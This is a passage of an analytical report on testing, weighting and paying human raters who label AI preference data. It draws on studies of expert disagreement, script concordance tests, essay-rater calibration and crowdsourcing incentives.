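Guessing is only one reason why an expert's choice might differ from the key, and a low weight doesn't solve every problem:

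| Reason | Example | How often a careful expert matches the key | Is a low weight enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can work out the answer | Opposite verdicts on whether a vase in a blurry photograph is an antique | Half the time | Yes |
| Experts know the answer, but most people don't | Two answers to a geography question, with the majority's choice as the key | Almost never | No, the key needs correcting |
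| Experts apply different standards | An accurate but blunt reply and a kind but vague one | Almost always or almost never, depending on the expert's standard | Only if the developer can tell which items these are |
| The responses are equally good | Two punch recipes that differ only in the number of orange slices | Half the time | Yes, though dropping the item is better |

The vase and the orange slices fit the premise because the expert is equally likely to choose either option. The recipes would no longer fit if some raters firmly disliked orange, because those raters would choose the same way every time.

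*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) discusses the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. If 70% of raters prefer a response that names Florida, and the developer uses the majority's choice as the key, every expert is marked wrong. Giving the item a low weight would limit the damage, but it would also waste an item that identifies experts very well once the key is correct. The developer can correct this key by looking up the answer, but that isn't possible when experts disagree because they apply different standards.

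### Why contested items do the most damage

Suppose someone whose dog has died asks whether going to the vet earlier would have saved it. One response says it probably would have, and the other is comforting but vague about the odds. If 70% of careful raters put warmth first and 30% put accuracy first, the item produces the same 70/30 split as a moderately difficult item on which 30% of raters overlook an error.

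But on contested items, the same people end up in the minority again and again, however able they are. Consider a test of 20 items, eight of which trade accuracy against warmth, with a key that favours warmth on all eight. Two careful raters with different standards take it, and so does a careless rater who guesses on those eight items:

| | Careful, accuracy first | Careful, warmth first | Careless |
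|---|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 12 other items | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Matches on the 8 contested items | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Plain score | 60% | 90% | 65% |
| Score with the examination design's weights | 28% | 88% | 55% |

The careful rater who puts accuracy first scores lower than the careless one. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because someone guessing on the eight contested items would match the key on at most one only 3.5% of the time. A longer test with the same mix of items wouldn't help, since the accuracy-first rater would still score about 60%. If the key had favoured accuracy instead, the two careful raters would have swapped scores.

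The weights in the last row assume that the crowd splits 70/30 on contested items and 95/5 on the others, so each contested item counts six times as much as an ordinary one. The careful rater who puts accuracy first would beat the careless one only if a contested item counted less than two-thirds as much as an ordinary one, and would reach a pass mark of 80% only if it counted about a quarter as much. Low weights would therefore work, but weights that depend on agreement are high for contested items.

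Choosing test items with middling agreement also brings contested items into the test. Suppose a tenth of the items in a pool are moderately difficult, another tenth are contested and the rest are clear. If a developer picks the items with 70/30 splits, half of the test items will be contested.

Checking each item's correlation with the rest of the test may not remove the contested items. In a pilot with only careful raters, 70% of whom put warmth first, each contested item in the example would have a correlation of about 0.63 with the score on the other 19 items, because the same people miss all of them. That is far above the 0.30 rated as good in the University of Washington guide. The 12 sound items would have a correlation of about zero, because careful raters miss them at random. A developer who followed the guide would keep the contested items and drop the sound ones.

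### How far experts agree about AI responses

This matters more if qualified people often disagree about standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists independently scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which of four AI models had written it.

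Agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The experts disagreed more on responses about suicide than on those about ADHD, where clinical guidelines are less prescriptive.

In interviews afterward, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold reply could drive them away. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. The three agreed least about boundaries (how clearly a response conveys the limits of an AI). Expert C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332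 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A gave 170 responses a 4 for boundaries, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

These figures probably overstate how often the three would disagree on preference items. This version of the intraclass correlation counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, such as when one rater gives nearly every response a 2 and another gives 4s, but strictness doesn't determine which of two responses a rater prefers. The link to professional outlook is also tentative, because there was only one psychiatrist of each outlook and nobody rated the same response twice. The paper's account of C is unclear too, because it defines 5 as the best score on every scale but interprets C's high scores on the harm scales as more harm. Jafari and colleagues call the study an existence proof and say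 that other panels need to repeat it.

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected preferences between pairs directly. They hired 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds, all of whom had scored 100% on an eight-item test. On the test, they had to identify, for example, which of two pieces of code had more comments or was divided into more modules. The experts then compared 2,944 pairs of working programs, some of them partly written by an AI model. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B).

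Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if both had chosen among the six possible ratings at random. For pairs that differed in the amount of commenting, the average difference was 1.93. The comparison with chance is rough, because the experts may not have used all six ratings equally often. Still, every expert could tell which program had more comments, but they disagreed widely about whether that made it better. A factual qualification test can show that raters notice such differences without making their preferences any more alike.

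Physicians in a much larger dataset agreed more often. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, includes physicians' judgments of whether an AI response meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Two physicians judged most cases, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two physicians who each said yes at random 77% of the time, the overall rate in the data, would have disagreed on 35%.

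Only 2.4% of the variation in the labels came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians could still have different standards, because one who puts accuracy first may approve as many responses as one who puts warmth first, but not the same ones. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician applying each criterion differently, those differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variation they had first attributed to the criteria alone. That suggests differences in how physicians read particular criteria matter more than general strictness. But 81.8% of the variation remained unexplained and could include both differences in standards and inconsistency. Physicians didn't judge cases in their own specialty noticeably differently, although the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician received.

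Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing than when the medicine was uncertain. They split on 28.0% of cases when the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. They were judging responses against criteria, so they could agree that a response should admit uncertainty without knowing the answer themselves. If they had been guessing on questions with no known answer, they should have split more often on those cases. It makes sense for developers to add context before treating an item as contested, because two physicians may prefer different responses when each has imagined a different patient.

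Narrow questions can produce much closer agreement. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians made 1,296 judgments of whether an AI model's answers met specific criteria. Each physician's judgments were compared with a reference drawn from the other two, with a fourth physician settling their disagreements. The match was close, with an average kappa of 0.81, but it varied by type of question. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the physicians averaged 0.96 for clinical calculations and 0.93 for spotting critical errors, but 0.81 for treatment and other clinical recommendations. Test items about calculations and errors are therefore safer than items about recommendations.

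### Checking for more than one answer key

Anthropologists and psychologists faced a similar problem when they studied a community's beliefs without knowing in advance what those beliefs were or who knew them best. Their method, cultural consensus theory, estimates the answer key and each person's competence together from the answers alone (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023, *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*). It can also show when the answers require more than one key.

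In the simplest version, for yes-or-no questions, person i knows the community's answer with probability D_i, the person's competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people then agree with probability

½ + D_i · D_j / 2

If everyone shares one answer key, a single number per person is enough to explain how much each pair agrees. Statisticians check this with factor analysis, a method for finding the smallest set of hidden scores that reproduces a table of correlations. A common rule of thumb is that the first factor should explain at least three times as much variation as the second.

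In the 20-item example, two careful raters who both put warmth first agree on 82% of items, as do two who both put accuracy first. This implies a competence of 0.80 for each rater. If all four shared an answer key, any two of them should agree on 82% of items. But a rater who puts warmth first and one who puts accuracy first agree on only 60%. A single competence score per rater cannot produce both figures, so a second factor appears.

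For ratings on a scale, a later version of the model assigns each person to one of several groups, each with its own answer key. It treats a person's private judgment as the group's answer plus an error, whose typical size is the item's difficulty divided by the person's competence. It also allows for each person stretching or shifting the scale when reporting that judgment. With enough raters, this could separate strictness like Expert C's from disagreement about which responses are better, but three psychiatrists are too few.

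The method needs many people to answer the same questions, while preference items usually get three to five labels. Gürkan and Suchow add that it treats every question separately, so it can't use answers to similar questions to predict answers to a new one. Their extension predicts each group's answers to new questions from a neural network's numerical representations of the things people judge, such as foods or jokes. In their tests, it worked better than the basic version when data were sparse. A developer could also run the basic version on a pilot in which a few dozen careful raters judge every candidate item.

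Finding two groups of raters who answer differently doesn't show whether they differ in standards or in knowledge. If the correct answer to an item is Maine, raters who wrongly believe it is Florida will agree with each other, just as those who know the answer will. To tell whether the difference is one of standards or knowledge, someone has to read the items on which the groups disagree.

Language models may be poor substitutes for people in such a pilot. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) fits separate consensus models to people's answers and to language models' answers. If the first factor explains more of the variation in the language models' answers than in people's, the language models may be exaggerating how much a culture agrees. A developer who relied on them could then miss contested items.

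### Partial credit from an expert panel

Medical schools have a way to score answers on which experts differ. A script concordance test describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new finding. The student marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how much the finding lowers or raises the diagnosis's likelihood or the treatment's suitability. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and each option earns

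credit = experts who chose it / experts who chose the most popular option

*Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) gives an example with ten experts. Seven choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0, so these answers earn 1, 0.29 and 0.14 points, and the negative answers earn nothing. AI researchers now use the same scoring on language models. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes 750 script concordance questions from ten international datasets.

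If a panel splits 7–3 over a preference item, the majority's choice earns one point and the minority's earns 3/7, or 0.43. Scoring the eight contested items this way raises the careful rater who puts accuracy first from 60% to 75%, and the careless rater from 65% to 74%. The careful rater now scores higher, but by only one percentage point, and the careful rater who puts warmth first gets 92%. On the contested items alone, the accuracy-first rater averages 0.50 points per item, while a person flipping a coin averages 0.71. Partial credit reduces the penalty for siding with the minority, but only a 5–5 split removes it, and then both responses earn full credit, so the item can't distinguish between raters.

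Test designers don't rely on partial credit for the most contested items. Wan and colleagues changed or discarded any item on which their panel's ratings split into two groups or spread evenly across the scale.

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, conclude that nobody should use this scoring. They object that its answer keys are logically inconsistent, since one key could give credit both for saying that a finding makes a disease more likely and for saying that it makes the disease less likely. They also found that a student who marked 0 on every question would have outscored most of the real students in one dataset.

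That dataset had a panel of only eight experts, so Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, repeated the check on three tests with panels of at least 15. Always answering 0 scored 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations below the average examinee on all three, but above random guessing. On a radiation oncology test it scored 52.2%, while medical students averaged 51.6%. The strategy would have scored two standard deviations below the mean if the share of questions whose most popular answer was 0 had been cut from 24% to under 7%. But the test would then hardly measure whether students recognize irrelevant findings. Two-choice preference items have no midpoint, but raters could use the same strategy on a scale that includes "about the same".

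The score also depends on who sits on the panel. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* compared panels of 20 on a test that 985 students took. The median score was 69.1 with a panel of junior doctors in training, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with experienced ones. The differences are small, but with a fixed pass mark they could change whether a borderline candidate passes.

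### Reasons and separate keys

A developer could instead score the rater's reasons. A rater who writes that the comforting response hides the likely answer about the dog has noticed what the item is about, whichever response they choose. The score would depend on whether the rater identifies a real difference between the responses, so raters with either standard could earn full marks.

Wan and colleagues asked 209 medical students to explain their answers. More than 99% of the answers that earned credit came with reasoning that matched the experts', and 99% of those that earned none came with faulty reasoning, so the explanations added almost no information beyond the scores. But the researchers had already removed or changed the items on which the experts disagreed, where explanations should matter most. One researcher also made all the comparisons with the experts' reasoning. Wan and colleagues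 cite an earlier study of trainee paediatricians, however, in which written explanations showed that some right answers rested on wrong reasoning and some low-scoring answers on sound reasoning.

Someone has to read the reasons raters give, and fluent writers may have an advantage. Raters can also have an AI model write their reasons. Mokhova and colleagues, who collected reasons for slight preferences, had to use automatic checks, manual inspection and comparisons with popular AI models to filter out people who might be doing this.

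A developer can avoid grading prose by using a separate answer key for each standard. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they begin, so that each rating is linked to an approach. They doubt that more discussion would produce real agreement, because one expert would have to give up a defensible approach, and the result might measure conformity to the group. A developer could apply their idea to testing by scoring each rater against a key written by experts who share that rater's approach. Both careful raters in the 20-item example would then score 90%.

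Raters need to declare their standard first, because if the developer used whichever key fitted best, someone guessing on the eight contested items would match it on 5.1 of them on average instead of four. Separate keys also require a panel for each standard, and people may not apply the standard they declare. The developer also has to decide which standards deserve a key, since even a preference for the longer response is a consistent standard.

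### Scoring expertise without an expert's opinion

For some qualities, a developer can create items whose correct order doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Dubois, Gros and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the expertise of workers for crowdsourcing applications*, tested people who rated the sound quality of music. Five of the 12 clips in each task had different, known amounts of added noise. They measured expertise by how closely a person's ratings reproduced the known order. In their example, a worker rates the five clips, from noisiest to cleanest, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 5, which puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order, reverses one and ties one.

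A developer could do the same with text by adding one, two or four factual errors to a good response. This would test how well raters notice errors, which is part of their work, but not how they weigh an error against a cold tone. This method therefore avoids contested items rather than scoring them.

Kong and Schoenebeck address questions without an answer key. The simplest approach is to pay people for agreeing with one another, but they point out that this can reward superficial work. In their model of students grading essays, graders who assess an essay's quality get the right impression 70% of the time, so two of them agree on 58% of essays. Graders who look only at the writing style are right about it 90% of the time and agree on 82%. Graders who check only the length always agree. Paying for agreement would thus favour checking length over assessing quality. Similarly, someone who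 knows that the answer to a question is Maine would earn more by saying Florida if most others say Florida.

Kong and Schoenebeck's alternative is to ask people for their own answer and, if they wish, for the answers that less careful or less expert people would give. It assumes that experts know what novices believe but novices don't know what experts believe. A person who knows the answer is Maine can predict that most people will say Florida, while a person who thinks it is Florida has no reason to predict Maine. The payment rules give higher rewards for more expert information, so people earn more by making an effort and answering honestly, as long as the assumption holds. The rules require either a known ranking of the kinds of information or enough items to learn that ranking.

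Experts with different standards don't fit this ranking. A psychiatrist who puts safety first may know exactly which response a colleague focused on engagement will prefer, and the colleague may be able to predict the psychiatrist's choice too. After a pilot, a developer could sort items by whether each side can predict the other's choice. If only one side can, the disagreement probably reflects a difference in knowledge, and the item may be worth keeping with a corrected key. If both can, the item is probably contested.

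## Whether a test score predicts later labelling

A test measures a rater's work on only one occasion, even if its answer key is sound and none of its items are contested. The fifth premise of the examination design is that the score predicts the quality of the rater's later labels on ordinary items. Psychologists call this predictive validity and usually measure it as the correlation between test scores and a later measure of the same people's work.

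To test the premise directly, a developer would give applicants a test, admit all of them regardless of score, and have them label ordinary preference items for several weeks. Experts who hadn't seen the scores would then judge a random sample of each rater's labels. Admitting everyone is expensive, but if only the high scorers stay, the developer never learns how well the others would have labelled.

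No published study appears to have tested whether preference raters' screening scores predict their later labelling, and an ordinary qualification test can't show this. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a paper on using AI models as judges, describes a ten-example test for people recruited on Prolific. Applicants needed more than 80% to pass, so the 21 who qualified had each got nine or ten right. That leaves almost no difference in test scores to compare with differences in later work.

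The later labels are also hard to judge because the experts make mistakes. One rater might be right on 85% of items, another on 70%, and the expert on 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the first rater will match the expert 71% of the time and the second 62%. The 15-point gap in accuracy becomes a nine-point gap in agreement with the expert, so a study would need more labels to detect it.

### Screened workers who rated summaries

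The closest thing to a direct test is *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022), which screened 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers to rate document summaries. Each worker judged three summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. An attention check eliminated 62 people, and only 26 passed the whole test with at most one mistake. Twelve of the 26 then completed an endurance task of 40 ratings, which took about an hour.

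Eight of those twelve finished a later task, in which they rated how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their agreement was 0.534 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.080 among 276 unscreened workers. Keeping only the unscreened workers who had spent a plausible time reading and finished at least three batches hardly changed their agreement, so the screening probably selected for more than speed and persistence. But some of the difference may come from practice, because the screened workers had already practised on the endurance task and each completed 30 batches, while the unscreened workers averaged two.

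The screened workers' agreement did not show that their ratings were accurate. On a sample of 50 questions, their ratings had a correlation of 0.03 with those of experts (95% confidence interval −0.61 to 0.65). That interval is too wide to show that the screening failed, but the result provides no evidence that the screening found people who rate summaries correctly. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' on the same sample.

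### Evidence from essay marking

Companies that run exams have studied the question more thoroughly, because they test essay raters before letting them score real candidates. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) had 45 raters score 75 essays as a calibration test and then score another 100. The essays came from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an admissions exam for graduate schools, and all had vetted scores. Raters who were more accurate on the test were also more accurate afterward. The correlation was stronger for longer tests, though Ricker-Pedley considered it reasonable even for tests of ten essays. The ten-essay test classified raters the same way as the 75-essay test 87% of the time. That figure measures agreement between the two tests, not how accurately the short test predicts later work.

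Much of the advantage of longer tests is that luck affects their scores less. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of six percentage points between raters, and each rater's true accuracy never changes. Scores on a ten-item test would still correlate at only about 0.40 with accuracy on 100 later items, compared with 0.71 for a 75-item test.

Ricker-Pedley also tried failing any rater who gave a score far from the vetted one. This rule correlated more strongly with later accuracy, but it made short tests much worse at classifying raters. A rater who makes such an error on 3% of essays has a 74% chance of making none in ten essays, but only a 10% chance of making none in 75.

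*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) gives a better idea of how strong the link is in ordinary work. It covers 1,329 raters who scored short answers from a US school exam on a scale from 0 to 2. To qualify, a rater had to match the vetted score on at least 70% of a set of ten answers and never be two points off. Those who failed got a second set. The company then hid vetted answers among the real ones, at 5% of the total, and compared 644,670 scores with the vetted scores.

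Raters who scored higher on the qualification sets were only slightly more accurate later. The average error was about 0.16 points per answer, and a qualification score ten percentage points higher was associated with an average error at most about 0.01 points lower. Raters who had been two points off at least once while qualifying had an average error 0.02 points higher than comparable raters who hadn't.

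Raters differed in accuracy, but their qualification scores captured very little of the difference. Although differences between raters accounted for only 3% of the variation in individual errors, they add up over many answers. The published variance implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 points between raters, so a rater one standard deviation better than average was off by 0.10 points per answer, and a rater one standard deviation worse than average was off by 0.22.

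The test score would probably have predicted later labelling better if every applicant had gone on to score answers. When a test excludes low scorers, the correlation between test scores and later labelling is smaller among those who remain than among all applicants. If the correlation is 0.15 among those admitted, and their test scores have half the standard deviation of all applicants' scores, the standard correction gives 0.29 for all applicants. Supervisors also monitored the raters and gave them feedback, which may have narrowed the differences that the test was supposed to predict.

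Neither scoring experience nor level of education predicted accuracy, and current teachers did no better than the other raters. This is some evidence against selecting raters by credentials, which Wang and colleagues did for NVIDIA's dataset. But all these raters had a four-year degree, and they were marking schoolwork. The paper cites an earlier study of a biology exam in which the link between education and accuracy depended on how much thought the items took to mark. A chemistry degree may still help raters compare two answers about chemistry.

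### How long a calibration lasts

*Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes a study in which 46 experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring, and Wendler and colleagues concluded that daily calibration may be unnecessary. However, *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* (Finn, Wendler and colleagues, 2018) reports that raters' accuracy in real scoring fell as the number of days since their last session increased. It would make sense to retest preference raters when they return from a break, even if they have passed before.

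As a group, the raters of school answers did not become noticeably more or less accurate over time, but each rater's accuracy varied considerably from day to day. Raters on evening shifts made slightly larger errors than those on day shifts.

### What carries over to preference labelling

Essay raters and preference raters both apply instructions to one text after another, often from home and with little supervision, so the findings about short tests, breaks and individual variation probably apply to both. Both also work on material that varies widely in difficulty. In the school exam, differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variation in errors, about seven times as much as differences between raters. A developer who compares two raters' later accuracy should therefore use the same items for both, or correct for how difficult each rater's items were.

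The vetted scores are the biggest difference. An essay rater works from a scoring guide and sample answers for each score, and tries to reproduce the judgment of the experts who wrote them. Coyne calls this extension. Preference items often lack an equivalent standard, and without one a strong correlation can be misleading. Of the two careful raters in the previous section, one puts accuracy first and the other warmth. If the developer tests them with a key that favours warmth, the first will score about 60% and the second about 90%. If it judges their later labels by the same key on similar items, they will get about the same scores again. The test will appear to predict later quality almost perfectly, but both results only measure how closely each rater shares the developer's taste. Later quality needs a separate measure, such as items with known factual errors or an independent panel.

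The essay raters' training was also much narrower than the range of work a preference rater may do. In the school exam, raters learned to score one item, or one type of writing for one age group, and qualified on that material. A preference rater may pass one test and then judge recipes, medical advice and computer code. Wendler and colleagues found signs that raters' accuracy differs even between the GRE's two types of essay prompt, so a developer should be cautious about using a score on recipes to predict a rater's work on code.

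### How raters can pass without working well later

Practice can raise a test score without improving later labels. If the longer response is wrong in most test items, applicants who compare notes may learn to choose the shorter one. Second attempts also help weak applicants. An applicant with a 60% chance of answering each item correctly has a 38% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, and a 62% chance of doing so at least once in two attempts. Coaching during the work can make a low score misleading, because a rater who started badly may improve. Zhang and colleagues, who collected Community Alignment, say they mainly tried to improve raters' work with extra guidance.

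Gold items fail in a different way, because raters can identify them by sharing notes. Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that too few gold items leave a project open to attack, citing a 2018 paper by Checco, Bates and Demartini on a scheme for attacking gold questions. Suppose 1,000 raters each label 20 gold items from a pool of 50, plus 180 ordinary items, and each ordinary item goes to five raters. Two raters who compare lists will share on average eight gold items but fewer than one ordinary item, so nearly everything on both lists is gold. With a pool of 2,000 gold items, they would share only 0.2 gold items on average, and a shared item would more likely be ordinary.

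Raters can also have an AI model answer for them, and the Community Alignment team suspected some of its raters of doing this. Attention checks do little to prevent it, because a language model processes the whole text, including any sentence that states which response to select. Harder items may not help much either. GPT-4 closely matched expert ratings of summaries, so an applicant could probably have done well on such a test by pasting it into GPT-4. Gold items chosen by a reward model are especially easy to pass this way, because the selection keeps the items for which one AI model has the most certain predictions.

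If a rater uses AI only for the test, the score will overstate the quality of the later labels. If the rater uses AI for both the test and the labelling, the score may predict the later labels very well, but the developer is paying a person for AI labels. Raters who use the same model will also agree with each other unusually often, so a check based on agreement would favour them. Supervising the entrance test prevents cheating on it, but not during the later work.

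### Aiming for the pass mark

Raters who know how a developer will judge them can also adjust their effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two ways of paying them. A pass-or-fail bonus adds a fixed amount to base pay if a rater's measured effort on n checked items is above a threshold. Linear pay rises steadily with measured effort.

The bonus gives raters little reason to do more work than they need to earn it. Suppose a rater earns it by getting at least 80 of 100 gold items right, and the items are so clear that anyone who reads them will choose correctly. A rater who reads 80% of the items and flips a coin for the rest will average 90 correct and pass 99.9% of the time. A rater who reads only 68% will average 84 and still pass 89% of the time. Checking more items makes it safer to work just above the pass mark. If the developer checks 400 items instead of 100 and keeps the mark at 80%,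 the second rater's chance of passing rises to 99%.

The developer could raise the mark toward the effort it wants, but careful raters would then sometimes miss the bonus by bad luck. The analysis assumes raters dislike risk, so the developer has to pay them more to accept it. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how much worse off this leaves the developer than if it could observe effort directly.

The size of the shortfall depends on how far below the desired effort the developer can set the mark. The random error in measured effort is proportional to 1/√n. If the mark is many times that distance below the desired effort, raters can ease off at almost no risk. If it is at the desired effort, about half of the raters who work as hard as the developer wants will fail. The best position is in between, where easing off reduces a rater's chance of the bonus just enough to cancel out the effort saved.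 As n grows, the chance of passing responds more sharply to effort, so the developer can move the mark further away, measured in units of the random error. But the distance grows only as √(log n), because the tail of the bell curve falls so quickly. At that distance, the chance that a rater who works as hard as the developer wants will fail, and with it the shortfall, shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

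With linear pay, an extra unit of effort raises the expected payment by the same amount at every level, so there is no mark to aim for. The remaining loss comes from random error in the measurement, which makes each rater's pay unpredictable. The extra pay needed to compensate for that risk is proportional to the variance of the payment, and the shortfall therefore shrinks as

1 / n

Going from 100 to 400 checked items cuts the shortfall to a quarter with linear pay, but only to about 44% with a pass-or-fail bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no other payment scheme can shrink it at a faster rate than linear pay. These rates do not show which scheme works better for a particular number of items. Under both schemes, more informative checks have the same effect as checking more items, which is another reason to use clear gold items for measuring effort.

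The result also depends on raters being able to reduce their effort by small amounts. If they could choose only among a few levels of effort, such as full effort or none, the shortfall from a pass-or-fail bonus would shrink exponentially and no scheme would do better. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute that result to Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023).

However, linear pay can do harm if the answer key is wrong or one-sided. If the key favours warmth, a rater who puts accuracy first could earn more by always choosing the warmer response, and the developer would be paying them to hide a real disagreement.

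Real raters may also respond to money less predictably than the model assumes. Hettiachchi and colleagues review early crowdsourcing studies that found no effect of pay on quality, and later ones that found an effect on tasks where extra effort clearly improved the result. In one study, very engaged and very unengaged workers hardly reacted to pay, while those in between did better work when paid more.

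### Openly marked gold items

A developer can tell raters when they have answered a gold item and whether they got it right, instead of hiding all its gold items. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested these "visible gold" items on Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs with up to 14 faces. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. Of five standard remedies, including bonuses, extra pay for each face and dividing the task into smaller steps, only visible gold improved the work.

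The researchers then found that testing workers both at the start and regularly during the task maintained quality better than either alone, and that adding warnings and bonuses helped further. The best version they tried also varied how often it tested workers. It improved accuracy by 7.5% compared with no visible gold and by 5.7% compared with the basic version, so most of the gain came from the better design. They also cite a study of four other tasks, including spam detection and judging whether texts are positive or negative, in which training workers raised their performance by 5% and cut the time they took by 40%.

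Visible gold items change how raters work later, while an entrance test is only meant to predict it. With visible gold, it also matters less if raters share answers, at least for training, because the developer wants them to learn from these items. The developer still needs separate hidden items to measure effort, since raters can try harder when they expect feedback.

But raters can learn bad habits from the training examples. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the choice of examples can bias workers, and that an even mix of answers produced the best results when workers judged relevance. In preference items, the better response should be longer about as often as it is shorter, and it should appear equally often on the left and the right. Contested items need more care, because feedback on them teaches raters the developer's standard, which would spoil a dataset meant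 to record raters' own preferences.

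## Excluding, weighting or modelling raters

The sixth premise of the examination design is that using raters' scores produces a better reward model than treating all raters alike. A developer can use the scores in three ways. The developer can exclude raters who score below a pass mark, which also saves the cost of their labels. The developer can instead keep every rater but give more weight to the labels of those who score higher. Or the developer can add a term to the reward model for each rater, describing the errors that rater tends to make, and so correct for them during training.

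### Weighting a vote

Suppose three raters label the same item. They are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, they make their mistakes independently, and either response is equally likely to be better. If a rater with accuracy p chooses response A, that choice is p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is better as it is if B is better. These odds multiply across raters, so their logarithms add up, and the best vote gives each rater the weight

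log(p / (1 − p))

The three weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. If the best rater chooses A and the other two choose B, A wins by 2.20 to 1.25 and has a 72% chance of being better. The two weaker raters cannot outvote the best one, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a plain majority.

In practice the developer only has test scores. On a 20-item test, a rater with a true accuracy of 70% will score between 60% and 80% about three times in four, and the ends of that range give weights of 0.41 and 1.39. The problem is worse for highly accurate raters. A rater with a true accuracy of 90% has a 12% chance of getting all 20 items right, which gives an infinite weight and lets that rater outvote any number of others.

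Shrinkage makes the weights more stable by moving each score towards the group average:

shrunk accuracy = ω · score + (1 − ω) · average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance in true accuracy between raters, and V is the variance that luck adds to a test score. If raters average 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points, ω is 0.53 for a 20-item test and 0.85 for a 100-item test. With 20 items, the weights become:

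| Items right out of 20 | Weight from the raw score | Shrunk accuracy | Weight after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | infinite | 88% | 2.02 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 83% | 1.58 |
| 14 | 0.85 | 72% | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 67% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0 | 62% | 0.48 |

This can change the outcome of a vote. If the three raters' accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% are only scores on a 20-item test, the two weaker raters now have a combined weight of 1.67 and narrowly outvote the best one. When raters differ very little, τ² is close to zero and the weighted vote becomes a plain majority vote.

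### Choosing fewer, better workers

Adding a better-than-random worker to a vote can't make it less accurate if the developer knows everyone's accuracy exactly. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, studied what happens when the developer has only a short test. They used the weight 2p − 1 for two-option items, which stays finite, and scored a group of m workers by

F = (sum of (2p − 1)² over the group) / √m

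A higher F means a lower ceiling on the vote's error rate. A worker with 90% accuracy adds 0.64 to the sum, one with 70% adds 0.16 and one with 60% adds 0.04. Because the sum is divided by √m, 256 workers with 60% accuracy would be needed to match the F of one worker with 90%. That exaggerates the difference, since a majority vote of about 40 of the 60% workers would be right 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent. But even a ratio of 40 to one is a strong argument for a pass mark if all workers cost the same.

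Because p is only an estimate, the method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. With ten control questions, a worker who gets nine right adds 0.60, while eight right adds 0.29 and seven adds 0.07. The algorithm ranks the workers and keeps however many from the top give the highest F. A new worker raises F only if they add at least about half the group's average, so someone with seven right answers would not join a group whose members each got nine. One flaw is that the penalty vanishes for a perfect score. A worker with 80% accuracy gets all ten questions right 11% of the time, and the method then treats that worker as infallible.

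Li and Liu tested the algorithm on three datasets with 31 to 39 workers each. The tasks were answering general-knowledge questions, matching technical terms to Wikipedia pages and identifying birds in photographs. The algorithm chose fewer than ten workers in every experiment, and their votes were about as accurate as those of much larger groups, or more accurate. Log-odds weights sometimes did worse than the simpler weights 2p − 1, because ten control questions produced too many extreme scores.

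These results support excluding weak workers when questions have correct answers and one worker can answer many of them. A preference dataset may need hundreds of thousands of labels, and if six people provided all of them, the reward model would learn any tastes those six shared.

### When each item has only one label

Weighted votes require several labels per item, because when an item has only one label, that rater's choice wins at any positive weight. A developer with a fixed budget may prefer to label more items once each. Huang and colleagues note that very few public preference datasets provide multiple labels.

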